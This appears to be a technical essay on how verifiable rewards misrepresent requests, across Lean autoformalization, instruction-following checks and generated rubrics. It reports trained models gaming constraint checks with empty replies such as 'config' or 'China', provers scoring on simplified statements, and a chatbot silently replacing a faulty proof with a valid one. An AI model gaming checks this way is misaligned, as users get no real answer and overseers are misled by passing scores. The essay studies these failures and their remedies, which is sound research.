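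Both ByteDance and Harmonic had people translate the 2025 IMO problems into Lean. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, translated its own intermediate steps, or lemmas, from English into Lean, and often got them wrong. These errors could not make the final proof wrong, because Lean's kernel checks the whole proof. A mistranslated lemma either helps to prove the problem statement that people wrote or is useless.

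### When the statement has to match the problem

An AI system that entered a contest without human help would have to read the problem in English, write the Lean statement and then prove it. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) measured how often the whole process works. miniF2F is a benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, each with an English version and a Lean version. The researchers gave a translator the English version, gave a prover the first Lean output that compiled and looked faithful, and had Lean experts compare the proved theorem with the original problem.

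In separate reports, the best translator scored 97% and the prover scored 69%. Together they solved about 36% of the problems, compared with the roughly 67% expected if those scores had held and the failures were independent.

Errors in the benchmark caused much of the loss. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of its Lean statements, which researchers had used for years to compare provers. Some statements omitted part of the problem or added a helpful assumption, and others covered only non-negative numbers when the problem concerned all real numbers. In one problem, the task is to find x if √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9. The answer is 72, but the Lean version required a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), so a prover could earn full credit without finding x.

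Sixteen statements were impossible to prove. One was that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for any real number r satisfying ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. This is true in school mathematics, where a negative r has a negative cube root and so cannot satisfy the equation. For positive r, cubing the equation gives r + 1/r = 18, and cubing again gives r³ + 1/r³ = 5778.

The person who wrote the Lean statement copied the problem symbol for symbol, using the power function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, to raise r to the power 1/3. For negative numbers, this function returns the real part of a complex root, so the result for −8 is 1, where a school student would write −2. In general, a negative r gives half the cube root of −r. If u is the cube root of −r, the equation becomes u/2 + 2/u = 3, which has the solutions u = 3 ± √5. The solution u = 3 − √5 gives r ≈ −0.446, for which r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

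All results in the next table use the same translator, a model named Kimina, on the 244 test problems. "Lenient" scoring counts any accepted proof, while "strict" scoring excludes proofs of drastically simplified problems.

| Version of the problems | Kimina prover, lenient | Kimina prover, strict | Goedel-V2 prover, lenient | Goedel-V2 prover, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original miniF2F | 60.2% | 35.2% | 77.5% | 49.2% |
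| Corrected, answers supplied | 62.3% | 58.6% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, original contest wording | 56.1% | 52.0% | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original problems, strict scoring lowers the Kimina prover's score by 25 points and the stronger Goedel-V2's by 28. Across all five provers that Ospanov and colleagues tried with this translator, between 37% and 43% of the proofs that lenient scoring accepted were of drastically simplified problems. Goedel-V2 solved more problems than Kimina, including more of the simplified ones. If lenient scoring had been used as a training reward, roughly two in five rewards would have been false positives.

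After the corrections, the difference between lenient and strict scoring falls to about 4 points, which suggests that the translator was not the main source of error. Human experts judged that 90.6% of its outputs matched the English it had received. Much of the error came from the English, which often left out information or differed from the original competition problem. This part belongs to M(x, y) − U(y), the error that comes from the request.

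### A judge with 128 chances

The 97% figure for Herald, the best translator, came from an automated judge. One language model translates the Lean statement back into English, and another checks whether the result means the same as the original. Ospanov and colleagues repeated the procedure with a newer judge, which passed 97.5% of Herald's translations of the test problems, while Lean experts passed 62.7%.

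These two numbers aren't directly comparable. Herald produced up to 128 translations of each problem, and the experts looked only at the first one that compiled, while the judge could choose from the full set. With a single translation per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts. It passed 49.6% of Herald's outputs and 58.6% of Kimina's, while the experts passed 55.3% and 88.1%.

Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge is more likely to hallucinate when it has more samples. A simpler explanation is that, given enough attempts, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will probably accept a bad translation. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad translations is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. The true figure would be lower because real mistakes are not independent. A judge that misses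 a dropped condition once will tend to miss it again. But the calculation shows how a fairly accurate judge can still accept at least one translation of nearly every problem. Training an autoformalizer against such a judge would also select for translations it wrongly accepts, over many more attempts.

The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer translators may do better. But the selection effect would appear with any judge that sometimes makes mistakes, however new the models are.

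### What a successful proof says about the translation

Finding a proof is sometimes evidence that the Lean statement was right. The Xena post discusses the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which the company Axiom proved in Lean with AI. The definitions behind the statement run to about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that the statement is right.

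This is reasonable for that theorem because its statement is a complete list. If a definition in the list described the wrong group, the right group would be missing and the theorem would be false, so most mistakes would make a proof impossible. A proof could still be possible if a mistake made the list too broad.

For contest problems, a successful proof can be evidence that the statement was mistranslated. Ospanov and colleagues tested five provers on 36 validation problems that the old benchmark had drastically simplified. The provers solved between 26 and 31 of the simplified versions, but only 7 to 19 of the corrected ones. If mistranslated problems tend to be easier than the real ones, they will make up a larger share of the proved statements than of the original set.

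The two cases fit one formula. If a share p of translations is faithful, and a prover succeeds on a share a of faithful statements and a share b of unfaithful ones, then the faithful share among its successes is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This example uses p = 0.63, close to the experts' rating of Herald, and a = 0.5. If most errors make a statement false, b might be 0.1, and 89% of the proved statements would be faithful. If most errors make a statement easier to prove, b might be 0.8, and the share would fall to 52%. The values of a and b are invented, but whether the share of faithful statements rises or falls depends only on which of the two is larger. A project that keeps only the statements it can prove, because it assumes they are correct, could end up with a smaller share of faithful statements than it started with.

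### Lean code published with a paper

Since 2026, AI companies have released mathematics papers with Lean code, but the code does not always translate the paper's main result. Xena examined OpenAI's release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, the Lean for around 38 (13%) neither states nor proves the main result.

OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code checked each paper's main theorem. It only supplied code with each paper, and the post's author thinks it published before some of the translations were finished. Paper 194, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, a substantial but smaller result. The error arises only if a reader or a training pipeline treats Lean code that compiles as proof that the main theorem has been checked. A program that did this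 could reward all 38 papers.

The obvious remedy is to read the statement, which is usually easy for a Lean expert. The effort depends on the length of the definitions, not the length of the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but Mathlib contains a short statement of the theorem that its maintainers have checked, so nobody needs to read a proof of that statement. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, even without a proof. A later section discusses how reliably people can review such material.

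*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The theorem is proved in Lean, and OpenAI also published a paper that gives the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Bastounis and colleagues compared the intermediate results in OpenAI's paper with their Lean counterparts.

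Two of the Lean statements did not match the paper's. One is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of the solution to an equation on a two-dimensional periodic surface, including the solution's first m derivatives, by the size of a given source function. The paper's bound uses the source's first m + 4 derivatives. The Lean bound is weaker because it uses the first m + 5.

The two proofs require different numbers of derivatives because they sum a series differently. The solution is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If m + 4 derivatives of the source are controlled, the wave at frequency k shrinks like (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). Solving the equation adds 1 to the exponent, and taking m derivatives adds m, so the total is −(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3. In two dimensions such a sum is finite if the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an exponent of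 −4, so it requires a fifth. By this count, the paper's lemma looks correct, and the Lean version assumes one more derivative than it needs.

The other mismatch is larger. Both proofs show that two solutions must coincide, but they bound a term involving pressure differently. The paper's bound uses a quantity B, which measures how far apart the two velocities are. The Lean bound also contains a quantity A, which measures how sharply the difference between the velocities varies from place to place. Neither bound follows easily from the other, because the Lean proof splits the term differently and uses other inequalities.

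Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They argue only that the Lean code does not establish that it is. A checked proof of the theorem does not show that the paper's own argument works, so the paper needs the same human scrutiny as any other.

In a smaller example, a chatbot was asked to translate a faulty proof of a true claim into Lean. The claim was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The chatbot returned a proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who looked only at the result might conclude that Lean had accepted the original argument.

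Whether this counts as a translation error depends on the request. If the user wants to know whether the claim is true, the chatbot and the Lean code for Navier–Stokes both meet that request. If the user wants to know whether a particular argument is valid, the specification should describe the argument, but it describes only the claim. A prover rewarded for any accepted proof has an incentive to replace a broken argument with a working one. OpenAI describes its code as a formalization of the results in the paper, which could mean the main theorems or every lemma, so calling the missing derivative a "mistranslation" is somewhat harsh.

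It fits better where the stated aim was to translate whole texts. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in 2026 that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one book, Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements. A Lean user who went through the translated statements could not find one without a fatal error. Meta's process included checks of faithfulness, but other AI models performed most of them.

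### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also offer a theoretical result, which they summarise as the claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and no program can answer it in every case. Their argument puts translation above it, in these steps:

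1. A textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n and x₁ to x_k, where k is at least 9. It picks one polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
2. The definition takes for granted that N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r refer to nothing, and a faithful translation is impossible.
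3. A trustworthy translator always gives an output. It produces either a faithful translation or a notice that the text cannot be translated.
4. Such a translator would therefore reveal, for every polynomial, whether N exists.
5. Polynomials can imitate programs. By a theorem that settled the tenth of David Hilbert's famous list of problems, for any program there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
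6. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not always decide this.

A simple search gives some intuition for the last step. It uses such a device to check input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, the search will find it. Otherwise the search never ends, so it can never establish that no such input exists. The paper proves that no cleverer use of the device would help. It then builds harder versions of the textbook example by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N. Each layer makes the problem unsolvable even with a more powerful imaginary device, which is the precise meaning of "harder than any computational problem".

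The mathematics from step 4 onward is sound. The argument depends on its requirements for a translator, which are open to dispute.

The problem can have a faithful translation even if N does not exist. A translator could write that for every natural number n, if n is the smallest one for which the equation has no solution, then (1/(n + 1) + 1)² equals the expanded form. Alternatively, it could add the existence of N to the claim. Both are ordinary Lean statements that a program can write without knowing whether N exists. That question is left to the prover, where hard questions about truth belong. Translating the Riemann hypothesis into Lean likewise did not require anyone to know whether it was true.

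Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the textbook contains no "if", so inserting one changes the text. By that strict standard, their conclusion follows. But choosing between the two Lean versions depends on whether the textbook's author meant to assert that N exists, and a device that solved the halting problem would not help determine that.

In practice, the translator also doesn't need to answer every time. A cautious translator could translate the passage when it can prove that N exists, and otherwise report that it found no proof. It would never produce an unfaithful translation, though it would sometimes decline a passage that was fine. The theorem allows such a translator, because it rules out only those that answer every time and are always right. A training pipeline with a million problems can do without some of them. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular programs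 halt even though the halting problem is undecidable.

Finally, the result concerns the worst case over all polynomials and is unrelated to the failures described above. A translator could have noticed that Fermat's theorem excludes zero, that a cube root in Mathlib differs from the school version, or that x = 72 was missing, all without solving an undecidable problem. The result therefore sets no useful limit on how far the experts' 62.7% could rise.

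The example shows a weakness in the method many systems use, which is to generate a translation, check whether Lean accepts it, and try again if not. Lean can accept a translation of the textbook passage even when N does not exist, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues take the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so N does not exist. The Lean code sets N to 0 and r to 1 without a warning, and the kernel correctly confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. A translator rewarded for statements that compile and have a proof would receive full reward for this one.

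## Instructions reduced to constraints that code can check

Spotting a faulty Lean statement can take an expert. Chatbot training uses much simpler specifications, such as "write at least 400 words", which anyone can read and a few lines of code can check. These checks are nearly always right, and the error lies in the part of the request they don't cover.

The approach began as a way to test how well models follow instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) used only instructions that a program can verify, because human raters are slow and expensive and a model acting as judge can be wrong. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas. They attached one to three of these to ordinary tasks, filtered out illogical combinations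 and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, used checks of this kind as a training reward. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues found that models with high IFEval scores often failed on unfamiliar constraints. They wrote 29 new constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and 58 others for a second benchmark, IFBench. A script builds each training request by adding one or more constraints to a task from a public dataset, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictions. Each constraint type has a small Python function that returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is usually the fraction of checks passed, so a response that meets three of four constraints earns 0.75. Pyatkin and colleagues call this training IF-RLVR.

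The script picks a check first and then inserts the matching sentence into the request, whereas a robot's parser starts with a sentence and searches for a formula. The sentence and the check therefore rarely disagree, but the checker still makes a few errors. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, a simple text comparison fails the response because of the added asterisks. Zhou and colleagues also offer a looser score that ignores such formatting and tries the response without its first or last line, but removing a line can wrongly pass a response that is over its word limit.

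### A reward without the task

A request in these datasets combines a task ("explain relativistic speed") with constraints ("use an emoji at the end of every sentence"). The specification covers only the constraints.

If every check is correct and a response must meet every constraint to pass, this omission produces only false positives, because a response that breaks a constraint isn't what the user wanted. But the omission affects every request in the dataset, whereas the parsers in earlier sections mistranslated only some requests.

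The reward doesn't penalise a response for doing the task, but a full answer has more chances to break a constraint. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of ending each sentence with the required emoji. An 11-sentence answer then passes with probability 0.95¹¹, or 57%, and a two-sentence answer with probability 0.95², or 90%. Training therefore favours the shorter answer, even though no check measures length. Yoon and colleagues show this happening on the same request. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, first answered in 11 sentences. After training on the checks, it wrote two, and the second was "Every sentence ends with an emoji."

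Other researchers have found replies that don't address the request. In an example from *Tulu 3*, the request is to measure a pen and reply in five paragraphs, and the model replies only with the words "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on. Pyatkin and colleagues show a maths problem about the price of flowers, where the reply must include several keywords and have at least 972 words. Their trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the price.

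*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tracked the decline as Qwen2.5-7B was trained on IFTrain, with full reward only for responses that met every constraint. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, while the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses had a high score and fewer than 30 words. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and earned full reward.

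### Higher scores and worse answers

The most careful measurements come from Yoon and colleagues, who trained five model set-ups on 95,373 of these requests, each with one to five constraints. The set-ups were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. In these runs, mentioned earlier, the average share of IFBench requests with every constraint met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, rated each response as an answer to the task alone. The average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and the rating fell in every set-up.

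Some loss of quality is unavoidable. For example, a summary in which each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet will be poor, whoever writes it. But ratings also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on requests where the model met the constraints both before and after training, even though its earlier answers show that a better response could pass. One such request was to explain a piece of Python code without repeating any word more than five times. Both answers passed, but the untrained model's short, sensible explanation scored 7, while the trained model's answer, "config", scored 1.

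Ratings fell further, by 2.05 points, where training turned a fail into a pass. When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model used the right symbol but listed the four words without defining them. Compliance rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which the untrained models had failed most often. Those answers also became much shorter, as expected from the emoji calculation.

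Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly released models. They compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models, each with one version from before RLVR and one from after. In every pair, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. This evidence is weaker because OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, which could have affected the answers.

Among leading models, those that met more constraints on IFBench also tended to answer worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one question with a full explanation, which three model judges gave an average score of 9.33. When also told to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That response passes the check, but the judges gave it 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model rankings, would also count it as a success because it measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint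 score alone.

### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Write t for the task, c for the constraints and y for the response. A model that follows the whole request should favour responses that are probable given both parts:

p(y | t, c) = p(c | t, y) × p(y | t) / p(c | t)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. p(c | t, y) is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which is what the checks measure. p(y | t) is the probability of the response given the task alone, and nothing in the reward corresponds to it. Both "config" and a proper explanation of the code pass the check, so the first term can't separate them. The second term is supposed to separate them, because "config" is an odd reply to a request for an explanation.

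Taken literally, though, the formula may favour the odd reply. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it shrinks as the response gets longer. In the emoji example, the average log-probability per token is −1.25 for the original answer and −5.05 for the two-sentence one. If the answers are about 170 and 30 tokens long, the total log-probabilities are about −210 and −150, so the short answer is more probable overall. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by using the average per token. Averaging is sensible and provides much of the protection against short answers, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

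The obvious repair is to add a bonus that grows with this average. It fails in a new way, because the most predictable text is repetitive. With such a bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, full of repeated phrases, and their rating dropped to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues therefore designed a correction, CALIF, that rewards a middle range of predictability:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
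2. A program computes the average log-probability of both answers given only the task. The answer with constraints sets a lower bound and the answer without them sets an upper bound.
3. During training, the program scores every new response in the same way.
4. Below the lower bound, the reward is the fraction of checks passed. Between the bounds, a response that passes at least one check earns an extra 0.1. Above the upper bound, the reward is zero.

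The lower bound marks how well the model kept to the task before training. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which suggests repetition. When all the responses to a request pass their checks, their scores differ only by the bonus, so it matters even though it looks small.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part contributes.

| Reward | Requests with all constraints met | Rating (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
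|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks and a direct bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF raised the share of requests with all constraints met to 34.64% and left the rating at 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The increase in compliance was about 43% of the increase from training on the checks alone. Part of the difference probably had no value, since answers like "config" count towards it. The two averages aren't enough to tell how large that part is without the share of responses that both pass the checks and answer the task well.

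A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model is a simpler remedy, but it works less well. At 50 times the usual strength, the penalty restored Qwen3-1.7B's rating to 3.98, but compliance then rose by less than one point. CALIF also helped on three other benchmarks, which grade responses against lists of criteria. It beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone beat them in 14.

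CALIF reduces the incentive to give empty answers but doesn't remove it. A one-word reply that passes its only check still scores 1, while a good explanation that fails the check scores 0. A model that can't yet meet a constraint while doing the task therefore still scores higher by dropping the task.

### Putting the task back into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed this problem in their own models and called it over-prioritising the constraint. To address it, they used a preference reward model, a network trained on human-style comparisons to predict which answers people like. If a response passes at least one check and the network scores it above 7, roughly its average score, the reward goes up by 1. If the response passes but scores 7 or less, the reward goes down by 0.5. Responses that pass no checks get no adjustment.

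The next table gives the results for the Tülu model. AlpacaEval 2 is a general test in which a model judges the quality of answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixture recovered most of the lost quality but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The network also rates only general quality, so a pleasant answer to a slightly different question could still receive the bonus.

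A stricter design makes doing the task a separate condition for the reward. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify what the user wants and judge whether the response provides it. The response must pass both this judgment and the other checks. If the model detects that a response ignores the task, the response loses the reward, just as it would for breaking a constraint.

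To measure how often models cheated, Guo and colleagues wrote trap requests, such as one for a blog title in double angle brackets. A model falls into this trap if it returns the word "title" in brackets. The added judgment cut the rate of such answers from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only checking scripts, the rate peaked at 65.74%. The traps detect four known patterns, including dummy lists and repeated filler, so the true rates could be higher. IFEval did not detect the cheating, since a model trained without the judgment scored 90.0% on it while falling into many of the traps.

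Goldstein and colleagues instead wrote criteria for the content of each section of a document, similar to the rubrics in the next section, and gave them most of the weight in the reward. With this reward, the same Qwen2.5-7B model kept writing several hundred words per response. Its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 after training on IFTrain. On AdvancedIF, whose criteria come from human experts, it gained 0.9 points, while the IFTrain model lost 1.8. The AdvancedIF differences are small, and the two training datasets also cover different topics, so the collapse in the IFTrain model's response length is stronger evidence.

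All these designs rely on a model for part of the verdict, but code can be more accurate for some constraints. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on pairs of responses where one response broke a constraint. For "hard" constraints on length, format or keywords, generated code picked the better response 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 31.5%. For "soft" constraints on style or content, code picked it 13.2% of the time and the model 48.1%. Scores below 50% probably mean that ties counted as failures. The model did particularly badly on length and keywords, which require counting.

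Peng and colleagues therefore split the constraints between code and a model. A language model wrote Python checks for the hard constraints in about 22,000 requests. This is ordinary intent parsing, and the researchers found "nearly no errors" when they read the code. QwQ-32B judged the soft constraints, about 78% of the total. Training with both kinds of check raised a Tülu model's IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5. The score reached 74.7 with code alone and 81.7 when QwQ-32B judged everything.

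The same model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a fall. This fits the idea that soft constraints on content make the reward depend partly on the task again. But the model started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve, and a second model's score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't have to produce empty answers. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon training recipe whose instruction-following stage uses a model judge with a rubric. During that stage, the model's IFBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.8, and its score on a test of longer conversations rose from 31.1 to 55.8. They saw no serious reward hacking, which they attribute to the model already being close to the desired behaviour. However, they first report general writing quality three stages later,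 so their results wouldn't show a moderate decline at this stage.

### Can a model's rating stand for quality?

Most of the evidence that answers got worse comes from ratings by language models. Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol instructions, adapted from Pyatkin and colleagues, that list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A brief, correct answer therefore loses marks for lacking depth, even if it would have satisfied the user. Since training on the checks made answers shorter, some of the fall from 4.51 to 2.96 may reflect the judge's criteria rather than answers that served the user less well.

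That can't explain "config" or "China", which nobody would accept as answers, or the collapse in length, which can be measured without a judge. The ratings are less reliable for small differences, so CALIF's rise from 4.51 to 4.59 is best read as no change.

Goldstein and colleagues asked people whether 305 passages met a stated criterion, and people said 78 did not. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, accepted 68 of those 78 when it read the whole document and 45 when it read only the relevant passage. A judge this lenient, if used as a reward, would accept many outputs that don't meet the criterion. This test differs from rating an answer out of ten, though, and a newer or larger model might do better.

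A rating also becomes weaker evidence once training rewards it. Yoon and colleagues replaced CALIF's bonus with one based on a model's quality ratings, using the same instructions as in the final evaluation. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the Tülu model's final rating reached 5.43, against 5.23 with CALIF. CALIF did better on all ten other measures, which covered IFBench's constraints and the three criteria-based benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the judge's bonus again gave the higher rating, but CALIF did better than both judges they tried on seven of the ten other measures.

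## Rubrics generated from a prompt

Constraint checks leave most of the task out of the reward because code can count words but can't check whether an explanation is correct. A rubric's weighted criteria can also cover content, such as "recommends a safe dose", because a language model judges whether a response meets them. Experts write rubrics slowly, so training pipelines usually have another language model write them, acting as the intent parser.

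### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question, usually together with a reference answer, and writes a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.
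2. The policy sees only the question and writes 16 responses.
3. The judge marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A program combines the marks into a reward, and training proceeds as in RLVR.

Mahmoud and colleagues use the following formula for the last step, where w is a criterion's weight and g is its mark:

r = (Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w| over all criteria

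A response scores higher when it meets positive criteria and avoids faults, and the division keeps r between 0 and 1. With a single criterion, such as a match with an answer key, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula puts his total deficit at 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but correcting all of it quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150.

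Suppose one response just recommends giving about 150 units, because correcting the whole deficit at once is risky. Another goes through the patient's data and the calculation, warns about overcorrection, and then recommends all 780 units.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Short, safe answer | Detailed, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
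| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says the deficit means severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The short answer scores (5 + 4 + 1)/23 = 0.43, where the 1 is for avoiding the fault in the last row. The detailed answer scores (5 + 2 + 3 + 1)/23 = 0.48, although it recommends more than five times the reference dose.

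Every mark in the table is correct, so this is a translation error. The question asks for a dose, but the dose accounts for only 5 of the 23 points. The simpler weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training rank the answers in the same order, with scores of 0.49 and 0.55. A careless judge could also credit the unsafe answer with the fourth criterion because it includes the calculation, even though it omits the reduced dose. That checker error would raise the unsafe answer's score to 0.61.

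An answer with both the calculation and the right dose can score 1, so a policy that sometimes writes such answers will learn to write more of them. The rubric does harm when the calculation is easier for the policy to produce than the right dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than the formula. A judge that reads the question and sees a recommendation of 780 units can mark the whole answer down, whatever the weights. The method therefore worked best when the rubric had less control over the reward.

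### What the generator needs to know

The bicarbonate rubric mentions 150 units because the language model that wrote it had the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the reference answer matters by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With a judge's overall rating as the reward, the trained model scored 23.9%. The score rose to 32.0% with rubrics written from the question alone and to 35.9% with rubrics written using a reference answer, about the same as with physicians' rubrics (34.8%).

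The gain from 23.9% to 32.0% suggests that even a rubric written from the question alone is useful. But the score was 31.7% when the judge had the reference answer and no rubric, so the reference answer helped almost as much as the rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for exam questions. Once a strong model had turned each exam into a rubric, cheap judges gave nearly the same marks as expensive ones, but nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer, which most real requests don't have.

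Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built a public dataset of about 110,000 prompts with generated rubrics. They found that rubrics written from the prompt alone tend to drift towards generic or irrelevant criteria, and they used three steps to prevent this:

1. The generator sees a sample response as well as the prompt, and follows a list of principles, such as testing one thing per criterion.
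2. Several models write rubrics for the same prompt, and another call to a model merges them.
3. A model compares two excellent responses and adds criteria that only an exceptional response would meet.

Together, the steps raised a trained model's HealthBench score from 60.9% to 66.2%. With an extra stage of fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B reached 69.3%, while GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 67.2%.

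The third step also takes the rubric further from the request. In one example, "Is the code correct?" becomes a requirement to handle an edge case within a certain running time. This helps separate strong models, which would otherwise all get full marks. But if the user wanted only a working script, a correct but slower program loses credit unfairly.

### Missing and invented criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compares generated rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of responses for which human preferences are known. In these pairs, the better response is easy to miss, for example because the worse one is much longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a few yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Each judge then chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated, and with the experts' rubric.

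| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The experts' rubrics added between 22 and 28 percentage points to the judges' scores. The paper's headline figure of 27% is also in percentage points, since DeepSeek rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a relative increase of 47%. Without a rubric, some judges scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the pairs are designed to mislead. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

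When GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full generated rubric. The generated rubrics seem to lack a few important criteria that sampling more rubrics doesn't supply.

Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics by comparing the generated criteria one by one with criteria written by experts. The methods missed between 46% and 74% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'.

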